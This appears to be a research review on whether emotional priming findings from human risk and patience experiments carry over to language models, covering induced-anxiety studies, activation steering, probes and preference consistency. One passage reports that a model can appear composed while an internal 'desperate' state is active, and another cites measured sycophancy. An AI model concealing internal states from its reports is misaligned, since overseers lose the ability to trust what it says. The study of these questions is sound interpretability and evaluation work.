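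Bennett, Fulton and Forbes (2024), in *Chasing emotional losses*, cite published findings that good moods increase risk-taking and others that they decrease it. The findings on bad moods conflict in the same way. Theories have been proposed to explain each result. For example, happy people may take more risks because they expect things to go well, or fewer because they want to protect their mood. In Bennett and colleagues' own data, 829 people chose between gambles and rated their feelings every few rounds. They took slightly more risk when they felt worse than usual.

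Those feelings weren't randomly assigned, and many presumably came from winning and losing in the game itself. Bennett and colleagues adjusted for the result of the previous round, but that doesn't account for longer runs of bad luck. In experimental asset markets, Gotsman, Noussair and Qu found that emotions induced by virtual-reality videos didn't affect prices, whereas trading strongly predicted how people felt afterwards. A correlation between mood and risk-taking may therefore mostly reflect the effect of outcomes on mood.

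### Random switching and the Afghan result

The price lists in the Afghanistan fear experiment are a further problem. Callen and colleagues attribute the gap between their two values for 150 Afghanis, 0.62 and 0.26, to a preference for certainty. Vieider (2016) argues that people who weren't really comparing the options would produce the same gap. The *American Economic Review* published a revised version of this comment, *Certainty preference, random choice, and loss aversion*, in 2018.

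Suppose someone finds the lists confusing and switches near the middle of both, at a 55 percent chance of winning on average. In the list with the sure payment, her switch point is taken as the value of the 150, so she appears to value it at 0.55. In the list with two gambles, the same switch point implies a value of (0.55 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.10. She seems to avoid risk in the first list and enjoy it in the second, with a certainty premium of 0.45, even though she has no preference about certainty.

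The original lists can't separate these explanations, so Vieider designed one that could. It offers a 50 percent chance of 150, and otherwise nothing, against a rising chance of 450. The value of the 150 is now the switch point divided by 0.5. Neither option is certain, so if people especially like certainty, this list should give a low value, like the earlier list with two gambles. Someone who drifts toward the middle will instead get a very high value, such as 0.8 for a switch at 40 percent or 1 for a switch at 50 percent.

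He tested 1,089 people in 24 villages in Karnataka, India, using rupees instead of afghanis. The results below are for the 865 who played for real money.

| Alternative to a chance of 450 | Average value of 150 |
|---|---|
| 150 for certain | 0.53 |
| Equal chances of 450 and 150 | 0.33 |
| Equal chances of 150 and nothing | 0.71 |

The first two rows reproduce the Afghan pattern. The third contradicts the certainty explanation, because people appeared most cautious in a list with no certain option. Random switching explains this much better. It is also a common problem in research on risk. *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (2022) notes that random choices look like a liking for risk in most risk tasks.

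The list with the sure payment may exaggerate caution for another reason. When the same sure 150 appears on every row, people can start to judge the gamble against it, so that winning nothing feels like losing 150. To check this, Vieider first asked participants to name the sure amount that they found as good as a 50 percent chance of 450. With that amount fixed, they then chose the chance of 450 that would match it. Consistent answers would have been 50 percent, but participants asked for 62 percent on average, even though a tendency to switch in the middle of the list would have pulled their answers toward 50.

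About 10 percent of the unpaid participants made the obvious mistake of switching back and forth within a list, compared with under 0.5 percent of the paid ones. The paid group also got fuller explanations, so payment may not explain the whole difference. The Afghan choices were unpaid too, so they may include similar mistakes.

None of this directly tests whether fear changed anyone's choices, and Vieider doesn't address that question. His model does suggest that fear could have lowered both values by making some people in violent neighbourhoods stop comparing the options and switch in the middle. The value from the list with two gambles would then fall about twice as far as the other. Callen and colleagues found drops of 0.04 and 0.10, which is close to that ratio. But the size of the drops counts against this explanation, because starting from the sample averages, about six in ten of the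 frightened people would have had to respond this way, which seems far too many. Callen and colleagues also found no significant increase in obvious errors after the fear prime, though switching once in the middle wouldn't count as one. So the reminder of fear probably had some effect in violent neighbourhoods, but a change in risk attitude is only one possible explanation.

### What a match with people would mean

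None of the three familiar claims is firm enough to serve as a benchmark. The largest experiment is evidence against the idea that a passing fear makes people noticeably more cautious. It tested anger less directly, because it induced anger only together with sadness and disgust, but no comparable evidence supports the claim that anger makes people seek risk. Evidence for the link between sadness and impatience still comes mainly from the 2013 experiments. The link may be real, and someone should repeat those experiments with a large sample.

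If a model turned down more gambles after a frightening story, its behaviour would match the result of the 2001 paper but not that of the experiment on 7,000 people. The simplest explanation may be that its training text, including psychology papers and fiction, contained many statements that fear makes people cautious and far fewer reports of experiments that found no effect. The model would then be reproducing a published claim about people, whether or not the claim is true. If the story didn't change the model's choices, that wouldn't show that the model behaves unlike people, because most people's choices about risk don't seem to change much either.

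Comparing a model with people is more informative when the human result is solid and most people would guess it wrong. Imagining food poisoning next month makes people more patient, which even the researchers who discovered the effect did not expect. A model that relied on the common belief that bad feelings make people impatient would probably become less patient. A model could still have learned the correct answer from the published results, although the abstract of Tunney and Raybould's paper describes the effect backwards, as greater discounting.

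## What replaces memory when the subject is a language model

The Ethiopian women who had lived with a violent partner had real experiences to recall when the interviewer asked about them. A language model asked about an upsetting experience usually makes one up. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe a scene that would make them feel a given emotion. One response for anger described watching a friend lose a job after months of hard work. The model made up this event, and instead of memories it had training text in which a great many people describe what made them angry.

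Models can recall things in a narrower sense, because they learn facts about public events in training. The recall prompt in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) asks whether a model remembers how an event turned out, and requests details such as the final score or the venue as evidence. It also has to tell the model not to make up details if it doesn't remember. But even a correct score is not a memory of something that happened to the model, so a priming experiment needs a substitute for personal memory.

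### The substitutes

The simplest replacement for memory is a story that the researcher supplies. Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, gave GPT-4 first-person accounts, each about 300 words, of traumatic events such as a car accident and an attack by a stranger. GPT-4 only read these accounts and recalled nothing. The human equivalent is the film clip or the imaginary hailstorm. Nothing in this design resembles exposure to the event, because the event happened to the narrator.

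A model can also write the story itself. Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023), in *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias*, had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 write about something that made them anxious, then placed the same texts before questions to six models, including Claude-1 and PaLM 2, so most of the six received a story written by another model. Ho and colleagues had each model write its own story and inserted it into the conversation as the model's answer to a question about how it was feeling. This second method looks more like recall, but it makes models harder to compare, because Llama may react more strongly than Qwen only because it wrote an angrier story.

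A prompt can give the model a past by assigning it a life history, such as that of a farmer who lost last year's crop. This substitutes for exposure, although the model is only playing a character who has been through the event. In *EAI*, Mozikov, Severin and colleagues assigned no past. Their opening instructions gave models such as GPT-4 and Claude Opus an emotion, either without a cause or with one attributed to the other player or outside events. The model then has nothing to recall, and the instructions make the intended emotion explicit from the start.

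Some unpleasant things do happen to a model during a conversation. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) describes a test in which the user asks an easy question, such as the capital of France, and then rejects the answer twice. In longer conversations, the average frustration score of Gemma 27B's replies rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth, where 5 or more counts as high negative emotion. More than 70 percent of its eight-turn conversations reached that level, compared with under 1 percent for models outside the Gemma and Gemini families.

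This is a good candidate for exposure, because the rejections were part of the model's own conversation. But the model's exasperated replies also stay in the context window, and models tend to repeat their earlier behaviour. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) measured this tendency for hallucination, sycophancy and refusal. It summed the probability that a model showing the behaviour would show it again and the probability that a model not showing it would continue not to. The sum would be 1 if the previous turn made no difference, and it averaged 1.31. Gemma's later frustration could similarly be a continuation of its earlier replies, with the rejections contributing less than they seem to.

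Agents with stored memory have the closest equivalent to human recall. The software keeps records of past interactions outside the context window and retrieves some when they seem relevant. *RippleMem* (2026), for example, searches its records by meaning, shared words and details of the episode, then decides whether to search further. A hostile conversation from last month can sit in storage without affecting the model until a question retrieves it. A researcher could randomise whether that question comes before or after the choice, as Anderberg and colleagues did with their violence questions.

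The form of the record may matter. In *ZifaMem* (2026), an emotional history covering several turns was more useful to a companion chatbot than a single snapshot. Adding a separate block of emotional information improved some scores with Claude but lowered an emotional intelligence score with Gemini.

In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) used pictures as cues, showing eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, pictures drawn at random from a set of 691 and asking what "past events or memories" each brought to mind. A picture of Michael Jordan and LeBron James crying led one model to mention the Lakers losing a championship to the Celtics. Zheng, in *Memory and Generative AI*, interprets such answers as recall of events from the training text. This fits the Celtics answer, since the Lakers did lose to them. It fits less well when a picture of a smiling James brings back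 "watching basketball games", because no GPT model has watched one and a fan would write the same thing. There is also no GPT model that has never read about basketball to serve as the unexposed group.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of texts, changes the model itself. Zheng trained versions of GPT-4o-mini on thousands of invented financial news stories, either all positive or all negative, and trained two more on restaurant reviews, one on positive reviews and the other on four thousand negative ones. The texts are no longer in the context window when the model makes a choice, but they have altered its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Fine-tuning resembles exposure in this way, since both persist without a reminder. A picture shown later can act as the reminder, and Zheng tried this combination too.

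In activation steering, the researcher adds a vector, a list of numbers associated with an emotion such as fear, to the model's internal activations while it answers. The method involves no story, recall or exposure, and its nearest human equivalent is probably a drug. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) compared steering with in-context priming in Qwen3-4B, a small model that reasons before answering. The primed model reasoned neutrally about the emotion it was supposed to have, whereas steering gave the reasoning itself an emotional tone. The two methods may therefore have rather different effects, even when a researcher gives those effects the same name.

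### Randomising texts instead of people

The experiment in Ethiopia needed random assignment to make two groups of different women comparable. With a language model, the same weights produce both sets of answers and neither run affects the other, so differences between subjects can't distort the comparison. If the model is open and answers without generating other text first, a researcher can also get the probability of each answer directly, which removes sampling error.

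The choice of texts is now the weak point, because the effect can vary widely from one story to another. In Ben-Zion and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's average score on an anxiety questionnaire ranged from 61.6 after the car accident story to 77.2 after the military story. Scores from repeated runs with the same story varied much less, with standard deviations of about 2 to 4 points. An experimenter who used only the military story would have had very consistent results but overestimated how much trauma stories in general raise the score.

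More runs of a single story can't show what frightening stories do in general. Suppose the true effect of frightening stories on a choice varies from story to story, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the model is about equally likely to give either answer. With 10,000 runs of one story, the standard error for that story is only half a percentage point, but the result could easily be off by 10 points as an estimate for frightening stories in general. With 25 stories and 40 runs of each, a tenth as many runs in total, the standard error for the general estimate is √(10²/25 + 50²/1000), or about 2.5 points, ignoring uncertainty about the runs without a story. This assumes the 25 stories are a fair sample, which they won't be if the researcher kept rewriting each one until it worked.

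The same reasoning applies to fine-tuning, where it is easier to miss. Zheng trained one model on each of four sets of texts. Thousands of answers can show that the model trained on good news differs from the one trained on bad news, but two models trained on the *same* news in a different order might also differ somewhat. To find out how much, a researcher would have to train several models on each set.

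Researchers also have to decide whether to compare the emotional text with a neutral text or with no text. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested their six models after an anxious text, after a neutral text about some fact, and with no text at all. Every model had higher anxiety scores after the anxious text than after the neutral one. But GPT-3 averaged 3.14 with no text and 3.09 after the anxious text, so its gap arose because the neutral text lowered the score. On a test of social bias, both kinds of text increased biased answers compared with no text, and the researchers couldn't distinguish the sizes of the two increases.

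The small talk in Ethiopia raised the same doubt. It is hard to resolve with people because an interview always contains some conversation, but with a model the extra condition takes almost no effort to add.

### Exposure by coin toss

With a model, unlike in Ethiopia, the researcher can randomise exposure too. One coin toss decides whether an upsetting event appears early in the conversation, such as a user insulting the model for ten turns. A second decides whether a later question brings the event up again or asks about something dull. In Anderberg and colleagues' equation, *V* (exposure) and *T* (the reminder) would then both be random. The coefficient θ would measure the effect of the event alone, whereas in Ethiopia it mixed the effect of violence with everything else that distinguished the exposed women.

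An event in the context window never becomes a memory in the ordinary sense. A woman who has been abused by her partner may not be thinking about the abuse while she talks about her favourite dress. But a language model still has any insults in its context available, word for word, when it answers a question about money, even if no one has mentioned them since. The event is therefore already a prime, and a reminder may add little.

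Putting other material between the event and the choice might help. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) trained a probe, a simple classifier, to detect the emotion of a user's message from the internal activity of Qwen3-4B and LLaMA 3.2-3B as they wrote their replies. The signal weakened as the reply went on, and it weakened faster for positive emotions. But the probe was trained to detect the *user's* emotion, and a trace too weak for a probe to detect could still affect a choice. Storing the event in an agent's memory is a cleaner solution, because the record has no influence until the software retrieves it. The researcher can then vary whether the event happened and whether the record is in the model's context when it chooses.

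### Two thought experiments

Suppose a researcher shows a model the story about the footsteps on the stairs, lets it reply, deletes the whole conversation and then offers it a choice between 50 dollars now and 80 in a month. If the software has saved nothing elsewhere, the probabilities of the two answers are the same as they would have been without the story, because the weights haven't changed and the context window contains only the question. A person still has the memory after handing back a questionnaire, and their heart may still be racing.

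The effect of in-context priming therefore depends on text that is present when the model chooses. For an agent's emotion to last, it has to be stored somewhere. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) used software that stored an emotional state and updated it each turn, which was enough to make emotions linger and then recover after a disturbance. When the software computed the emotion afresh each turn, emotions neither lingered nor recovered in this way.

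A partial deletion would be more informative. The researcher could ask the model to summarise a railway timetable after the story, then delete the story and keep the summary. If the choice still shifted, the story must have influenced it through the wording of the summary. As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for each word and uses them when it processes later words, so the results for the summary depend partly on the story before it. With an open model, the researcher could block access to the story's own words but keep the summary's stored results, then compare the choices with those from a run where an identically worded summary had no story before it. A difference would be evidence of something like a state that outlasts the text.

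In the other thought experiment, an agent's memory contains a record of a user insulting it for an hour. The researcher invented the record and tells the agent so just before asking the question about money. A person who learns that a frightening phone call was a hoax no longer has a reason to be afraid, but she may stay shaken for a while. If the call still affects her choices, emotion is a good explanation, because she no longer believes what the caller said.

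The same result would mean less in a model, because the insults are still in the context window and could affect the answer by association, without any emotion. If the choice instead went back to normal, the model had probably been using the record as a fact about its situation. The researcher should retract a dull memory in some runs, since being told that a memory was fabricated might by itself make a model more cautious.

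The model may also never have accepted the memory. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), researchers inserted a ready-made answer about a picture into the response of a model that handles images and text, then asked whether the model had intended it. The model accepted correct answers 97 percent of the time and rejected unrelated ones 99 percent of the time. Adding the unrelated concept to the model's internal activity beforehand barely changed its judgments, although earlier work on text models had found such an effect. The results suggest that the model compares the answer with the picture. An invented conversation from last month has no accompanying picture, so a model could check it only against other records and what it knows about itself.

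### Did the prime work?

Researchers usually check whether a prime has worked on people by asking them how they feel. With a model, they need to distinguish between recognising an emotion in a text, reporting an emotion, and having a state that changes later behaviour.

Ho and colleagues' check measured whether models recognized the emotion in a scene. Six models rated the scenes for valence, from −1 (very unpleasant) to 1 (very pleasant), and arousal, from 0 (calm) to 1 (highly activated), with 40 runs for each emotion. The ratings fell roughly where people place these emotions. But Ho and colleagues asked the models to rate the emotion expressed in the text, "not your own emotion". A model could therefore pass by understanding the text, and passing is little evidence of how the text affects its choices. Ho and colleagues found no average effect of emotion in the gambling game that followed.

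The ratings for anger and sadness overlapped in Gemma3-4B and Phi-4-Mini, so the researchers left both models out of the main experiment. This may have been too strict. They measured separation as the distance between the two closest ratings, so one angry scene with the same rating as one sad scene reduces it to zero. When models instead sorted the scenes into four named emotions, none of Gemma3-4B's scenes were misclassified. GPT-oss-20b, which the researchers kept, had the highest error rate, at 7.5 percent. Anger and sadness are both unpleasant, and two numbers may not be enough to tell them apart.

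Ben-Zion and colleagues asked GPT-4 to report its state by rating 20 questionnaire items, such as "I am tense", on a scale from 1 to 4. Its total score averaged 30.8 with no story, 67.8 after the trauma stories, and 44.4 when a relaxation exercise followed the story. In people, 30.8 would count as low anxiety and 67.8 as high.

The change is large, but the model may have been reporting the narrator's anxiety. The stories were in the first person, so it could have read the "I" in the questionnaire as the "I" of the story. The instruction to answer about its current state doesn't rule this out, because the narrator has a current state too. The comparison with the neutral text doesn't either, because that text was about legislatures with two chambers and had no frightened narrator. Testing a third-person version of each story would help, as would asking separately how the narrator feels.

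The researchers also put each of the 20 items in a separate prompt and repeated the traumatic story before it, so GPT-4's total score can't be used to tell whether any effect lasted from one item to the next. They call "state anxiety" a metaphor in this context, and they didn't test whether the stories changed any later behaviour.

Other reports vary with how the question is asked. Half of the twelve models that Coda-Forno and colleagues first tried failed a consistency test when the researchers reordered the answers or rephrased the items. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, kimi-k2.5 and gpt-5-nano rated how winning or losing various sums would feel. When they rated each sum separately, they gave strong ratings even to small sums and only slightly stronger ones to larger sums. When they rated all the sums together, the ratings were almost proportional to the amounts.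 The ratings also didn't reliably explain the models' choices better than the amounts did.

Coda-Forno and colleagues found that, across their texts, higher self-reported anxiety went with more biased answers, except in GPT-4 and Claude-1, whose training data may have included the bias test. This is more evidence than a questionnaire alone can provide, but a more dramatic text could raise both the anxiety score and the bias without one causing the other.

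Evidence from inside the model avoids some of the problems with reports. In *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the summary in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), they found 171 emotion vectors that causally influence behaviour, and a model could appear composed while its "desperate" vector was highly active. A questionnaire could miss such a state. The same summary says the method for finding these vectors in the largest models doesn't transfer directly to small ones, which matters because much priming research uses small models. Still, steering with emotion vectors changed behaviour in models from 124 million to 3 billion parameters.

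A vector that becomes active after a frightening story might represent the fear of the woman in the story. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats detection and influence as separate questions. Probes could distinguish emotions in a model's internal activity, and the researchers then used steering to test whether the same directions could change the emotional content of the model's writing.

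The most useful test for a priming experiment would be to leave the story in place and subtract the fear vector while the model makes its choice. If this removed the shift, and subtracting an unrelated vector of the same size did not, the representation of fear would be causing the shift. Masters and colleagues could not run this test on the students who watched *The Shining*.

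## Whether a model has time preferences and risk attitudes to measure

The third premise of the inference is that a model's answers measure a time preference or a risk attitude. Researchers can test this by asking an unprimed model about money and checking whether its answers follow the pattern a preference would produce.

A subject needs to meet only a few basic conditions to have time preferences and risk attitudes that can be measured. If it would wait a month for 80 dollars, it should also wait a month for 90, and it shouldn't accept less for waiting two months than for waiting one. It should find a gamble more attractive as the chance of winning rises. Its choices should also stay consistent under changes unrelated to the money, such as new wording, a different order of options or a different task. A subject can meet all these conditions and still be very impatient or very cautious.

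People's choices aren't perfectly consistent. In Vieider's experiment in India, the same villagers looked roughly neutral about risk on one price list and very cautious on another. It would be unfair to demand more consistency of a model, but its inconsistencies should at least be small compared with the shift that a prime is supposed to cause.

### Patience on a questionnaire

*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Preferences?* (Goli and Singh, 2023), an early example of this work, examined the effect of asking in different languages, such as German or Mandarin. Translation does not change the amounts and dates, so it is a natural way to test whether a preference stays the same when the question is reworded.

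In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave language models a 27-question form that psychologists developed for people. Each question offers a smaller payment today or a larger one after a stated number of days. The answers give an estimate of *k*, the same discount rate that Tunney and Raybould used. Qwen3-4B scored 0.0025, while Qwen3-8B, a Gemini model and a Claude model all scored 0.0016. In earlier research with people, *k* was 0.013 for a control group and 0.025 for heroin patients. At these rates, 100 dollars due in 30 days is worth about 72 dollars today for a typical member of the control group, 93 for Qwen3-4B and 95 for the other three models.

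The questionnaire scores suggest that the models are much more patient than people, but a second measurement of Qwen3-4B gave the opposite result. The researchers kept the immediate payment and the delay from each question and varied the later payment, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find the amount at which the model's answer changed. The median *k* was 0.018, about seven times the questionnaire score and higher than the human control figure.

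The questionnaire is published, so the model may have learned sensible answers to it in training. The search could also mislead. It repeatedly narrows the range to find the amount at which the model switches its answer, which works only if there is just one such amount. If the answers flip back and forth as the amount rises, the search still returns a single figure, which may mean very little.

The search found a tipping point for only 10 of the 27 questions when Qwen3-4B was asked to reason first, compared with 26 when it answered directly. In one case, the model turned down 620 dollars in a week for 31 dollars today. When the offer was 85 dollars, it had mentioned possible inflation as a drawback of waiting, although no plausible inflation could matter much in a week.

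### Steadier answers from larger models

Fish and colleagues got much more orderly results when they asked larger models to choose for a user. For each model, a curve shows the share of runs in which it waits at each size of the later payment. A perfectly consistent model's curve would be a step, jumping from never waiting to always waiting at a single amount. The researchers looked for the interest rate whose step came closest to each model's curve. Their reliability score is 1 minus the normalised area between the step and the curve, so a model that followed one rate exactly would score 1.

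GPT-5 scored 0.98 and Claude 4.5 Opus 0.95, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.80 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.75. Newer models tended to score higher, so Qwen3-4B's problems are unlikely to appear in every current model.

GPT-5's implied annual rate also hardly changed with the delay: 5.4 percent for one month, 5.2 for six months, 4.7 for a year and 4.9 for five years. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rate fell from 24.8 percent for one month to 12.0 for a year and 9.0 for five years. A falling rate could reflect special impatience about the near future, which is common in people, or a fixed inconvenience of waiting. In one run, Gemini turned down 105 dollars in a month partly on the grounds that keeping track of a future payment would be more than 5 dollars' worth of trouble for most users. To match 100 dollars now, a payment in a month would have to be about 102 dollars at 24.8 percent a year and about 101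 at 12 percent. A fixed inconvenience worth one dollar would therefore explain most of the difference between the one-month and one-year rates without any special impatience.

Fish and colleagues tested the effect of rewording by giving the user one of 36 names. The names had no significant effect overall, and differences between models accounted for 97.9 percent of the variation in rates. This is reassuring, but the test was weak because the rest of the question stayed the same.

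Estimates of Claude's patience differ widely between tasks. Claude's questionnaire score, a *k* of 0.0016, means asking for 4.8 percent more to wait 30 days. The Claude models that Fish and colleagues tested asked for only 0.5 to 1 percent more to wait a month. The questionnaire is a coarser measure, and the two studies may have used different versions of Claude, but the gap is still five- to tenfold. In the human experiments on patience, the strongest primes, which had people imagine future events, changed *k* only about threefold.

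### Answers that follow the form of the question

*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* used an eight-row price list with payments of around 20 cents and asked each model only for the row number at which it would switch. Grok-3 and Gemma each gave the same answer in every trial, while Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o gave scattered answers.

Identical answers can mislead researchers, as scattered ones can. A model that always answers "5" may have a firm preference, or it may simply favour that number. A researcher could find out by changing the amounts so that the same preference would correspond to a different row. The list also can't measure high levels of patience, because its highest discount factor is 0.95 for a delay of a few weeks. Most of the models in the EconEvals experiment would discount the later payment by far less than 5 percent over such a delay.

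Option order can have an even larger effect. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked 30 models 960 investment questions each. Every question offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger payment of $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. The table shows how often five of the models chose the ten-year payment when the question mentioned no deadline.

| Model | Six-month payment listed first | Ten-year payment listed first |
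|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 92% | 100% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly picked whichever option came second. Averaged over both orders, it chose the ten-year payment 62 percent of the time, but that doesn't show a mild preference for waiting. Balancing the order only keeps this habit from biasing a comparison between two prompts.

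GPT-5.4 did respond to the amount. It chose the ten-year payment 62.5 percent of the time when the payment was $100,000 and every time when it was $300,000 or $500,000.

Other questions in the set stated a deadline. If the deadline is one, two or five years away, only the six-month payment arrives in time. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 chose that payment in at least 97 percent of these cases. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose the ten-year payment about half the time. It was essentially choosing whichever option came first, since no more than 6 percent of its answers stayed the same when the researchers swapped the order of the options.

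The researchers attribute the Claude models' success to a crude rule of choosing the short-term option whenever the deadline is under ten years. But the larger payment arrives after exactly ten years, so a model that correctly took the deadline into account would also switch at ten years. Moving that payment to year seven would distinguish the two explanations.

### Less compensation for a longer wait

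Tak and colleagues had models choose between sooner and later payments with delays of up to 180 days, and fitted this equation to the choices:

P(later) = σ(b₀ + b₁d + b₂r)

Here *d* is the delay, *r* is the premium (the percentage by which the later payment exceeds the sooner one), and σ is a function that converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The model is indifferent when the expression in brackets is zero, or *r* = −(b₀ + b₁d)/b₂. If larger premiums make waiting more attractive, b₂ is positive. An ordinary impatient subject then has a negative b₁, so the required premium rises with the delay.

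For Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched on, the required premium for waiting fell as the delay grew. Qwen3-8B showed the normal pattern, in which the premium rises with the delay, though it discounted only weakly over short delays. Most of the other models didn't show the normal pattern, and neither did several that reasoned before answering.

The choice of offers may partly explain the strange result for Qwen3-4B. In one of the two sets of questions, the later payment was always at least 17 percent larger and came at most six weeks after the sooner one. A model with interest rates similar to those in EconEvals would choose to wait every time, except by mistake, so an equation fitted to its choices would mostly describe its mistakes. In that case, the result would not measure time preference.

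The results for Qwen3-4B are hard to reconcile with any single discount rate. Its choices were more patient than people's on the questionnaire and apparently less patient in the search for tipping points. It chose the ten-year investment over the six-month one about 99 percent of the time, yet when it wrote out its reasoning, it rejected a one-week wait for 20 times the money.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for evidence inside a model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, using activation patching. In this method, a researcher runs a model on two prompts that lead to different choices, copies the activity of one component from the first run into the second, and checks whether the choice changes. The components with the largest effects were in the second half of the network, especially one in layer 24. Activity in this region was ordered by time horizon, from seconds to centuries. Adding a steering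 vector at layer 22 multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4.

These experiments are good evidence that the model has an internal representation of time that influences its choices, but they don't show that it has a discount rate. Any model that can answer a question about sooner and later payments needs some mechanism for turning the dates into a choice, even if its choices are erratic. When this model had a deadline of one to five years, for example, it chose whichever option was listed first.

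### Risk and the axioms of rational choice

Expected utility theory rests on four axioms, and Tak and colleagues tested models on each. Completeness means the subject can compare any two options. The researchers counted it as a violation if a model changed its answer when they swapped the options. Transitivity rules out cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Continuity requires that some gamble between a better and a worse outcome be as good as an outcome in between. To test it, the researchers offered a choice between a certain 20 dollars and a gamble that paid either 30 or 10, raised the chance of the 30 in steps of five percentage points, and checked whether the model switched only once.

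Independence means that adding the same possible outcome to both options shouldn't reverse a preference. Someone who prefers 30 dollars to 20 should also prefer a 67 percent chance of 30 to a 67 percent chance of 20, if both gambles otherwise pay 10.

Models complied more often when reasoning was switched on. Tak and colleagues conclude that estimating preferences from models that answer immediately makes little sense, because such models often fail even basic tests.

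However, the prompts that tested continuity and independence instructed the model to maximise its monetary gain. A model can pass both tests by calculating averages correctly, whatever attitude to risk it would show without that instruction. The tests of completeness and transitivity didn't always specify a goal, so they are more relevant to whether a model has preferences of its own.

The researchers offered a choice between a sure sum of 10 to 100 dollars and a gamble with a similar expected value, without stating a goal. Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched to the gamble almost exactly where its expected value overtook the sure sum. The model showed little distortion of probabilities and valued each additional dollar almost equally. It was risk neutral, unlike most of the people in Dohmen and colleagues' experiment.

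Without reasoning, models' choices often barely responded to the difference in expected value. In a task with possible losses, some models even appeared more willing to accept a gamble when the loss was larger. Such choices fail the minimum requirement for measuring risk attitudes, because if they don't reflect an obvious improvement in a gamble, they can't show a change in attitude toward it.

The reasoning model made sensible choices about gambles, but not about buying and selling. Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B the most it would pay for ordinary objects, such as a mug and a notebook, and the lowest price at which it would sell them. On average it would pay 7.89 dollars and sell for 5.17, losing 2.72 dollars on each object it bought and resold. People usually ask more for an object than they would pay for it. The researchers suggest that models trained to be helpful may default to a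 fair price when selling.

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* tested nine post-trained models on choices between a sure amount and a 50:50 gamble, with sums of up to 12 pounds. Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-nano mostly chose the option with the higher expected value. They gambled at least 94 percent of the time when the gamble was worth more on average than the sure amount, and at most 10 percent of the time when it was worth less. GPT-4o-mini gambled 54 percent of the time when the gamble was worth less. When the two options had equal expected value, most models preferred the sure amount, which is consistent with slight caution. But losses counted only 0.88 to 1.59 times as much as gains, compared with about twice as much in people.

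Following expected value is a reasonable risk attitude, at least for small sums, but it could also mean that the model treats the question as an arithmetic exercise. Larger stakes would help to separate these possibilities. Most people would take a million dollars for certain over a 50 percent chance of 2.1 million. If a model gambled with 12 pounds but took the certain million, its answers would reflect more than an expected-value calculation.

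Further training can change how a model handles such questions. When Tak and colleagues offered a gamble with known odds and one with unknown odds, the instruction-tuned version of Olmo3-7B chose largely by the order of the options, while the reasoning version didn't. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found a similar difference in time choices. The original Qwen3-4B's choices changed gradually with the deadline, though they were often wrong. The later version, which the developer trained to answer without reasoning, gave a few fixed responses instead and showed a strong order effect. A baseline applies only to the release it was measured on, so researchers should measure it again after an update.

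### Feelings about money

If a model's choices are unreliable, a researcher might instead ask the model to rate how it would feel about winning or losing the money. Marks and Vollberg did this in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, with a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). They described the ratings with a power function, in which the strength of feeling is proportional to the amount raised to the power ρ. If ρ is 1, a tenfold increase in the amount makes the feeling ten times as strong.

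For GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5, the exponent ρ depended on the context in which they rated the sums. It was 0.16 to 0.20 when they rated each sum in a separate prompt, so ten times the money produced a rating only about one and a half times as strong. It was 0.34 to 0.56 when they rated the sums one at a time with their earlier ratings visible, and 0.87 to 0.98 when they rated all the sums together.

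The three contexts used the same model and the same amounts of money. A researcher who used only one of them would reach a confident conclusion about how the model values money, but a different context would have led to a different conclusion. Marks and Vollberg suggest that the model constructs its valuation when asked, much as people often do. The runs in which models saw their earlier ratings support this, because the same model produced nearly straight lines in some runs and something close to a step in others.

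Most models also rated gains more strongly than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash rated large gains at nearly the maximum of +50, but large losses at only about −25. This asymmetry largely disappeared when the models made choices.

To test whether the feelings influenced choices, the researchers let models choose with their own ratings still in the context window. Kimi K2.5's ratings predicted its choices better than a formula that assumed the same monetary preferences in every run, but no better than one that let those preferences vary from run to run. GPT-5-nano's ratings predicted its choices no better than even the simpler formula. Marks and Vollberg call this test inconclusive.

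They also do not conclude that feelings and choices draw on separate values. Isolated ratings may differ from choices because every choice compares at least two outcomes, whereas a model that rates one sum at a time has nothing to compare it with. The difference is still a good reason not to substitute feeling ratings for choices in a priming experiment. If a story made a model rate a 10-pound gain less highly, it wouldn't follow that the model would give up any money to avoid a gamble.

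### Whose money, and who waits?

Tak and colleagues published Qwen3-8B's reasoning about a choice between $20 and $30. The model wrote that it didn't "have personal preferences or the ability to receive money". It alternated between $30 and "Indifferent", concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", and then answered that it preferred $30.

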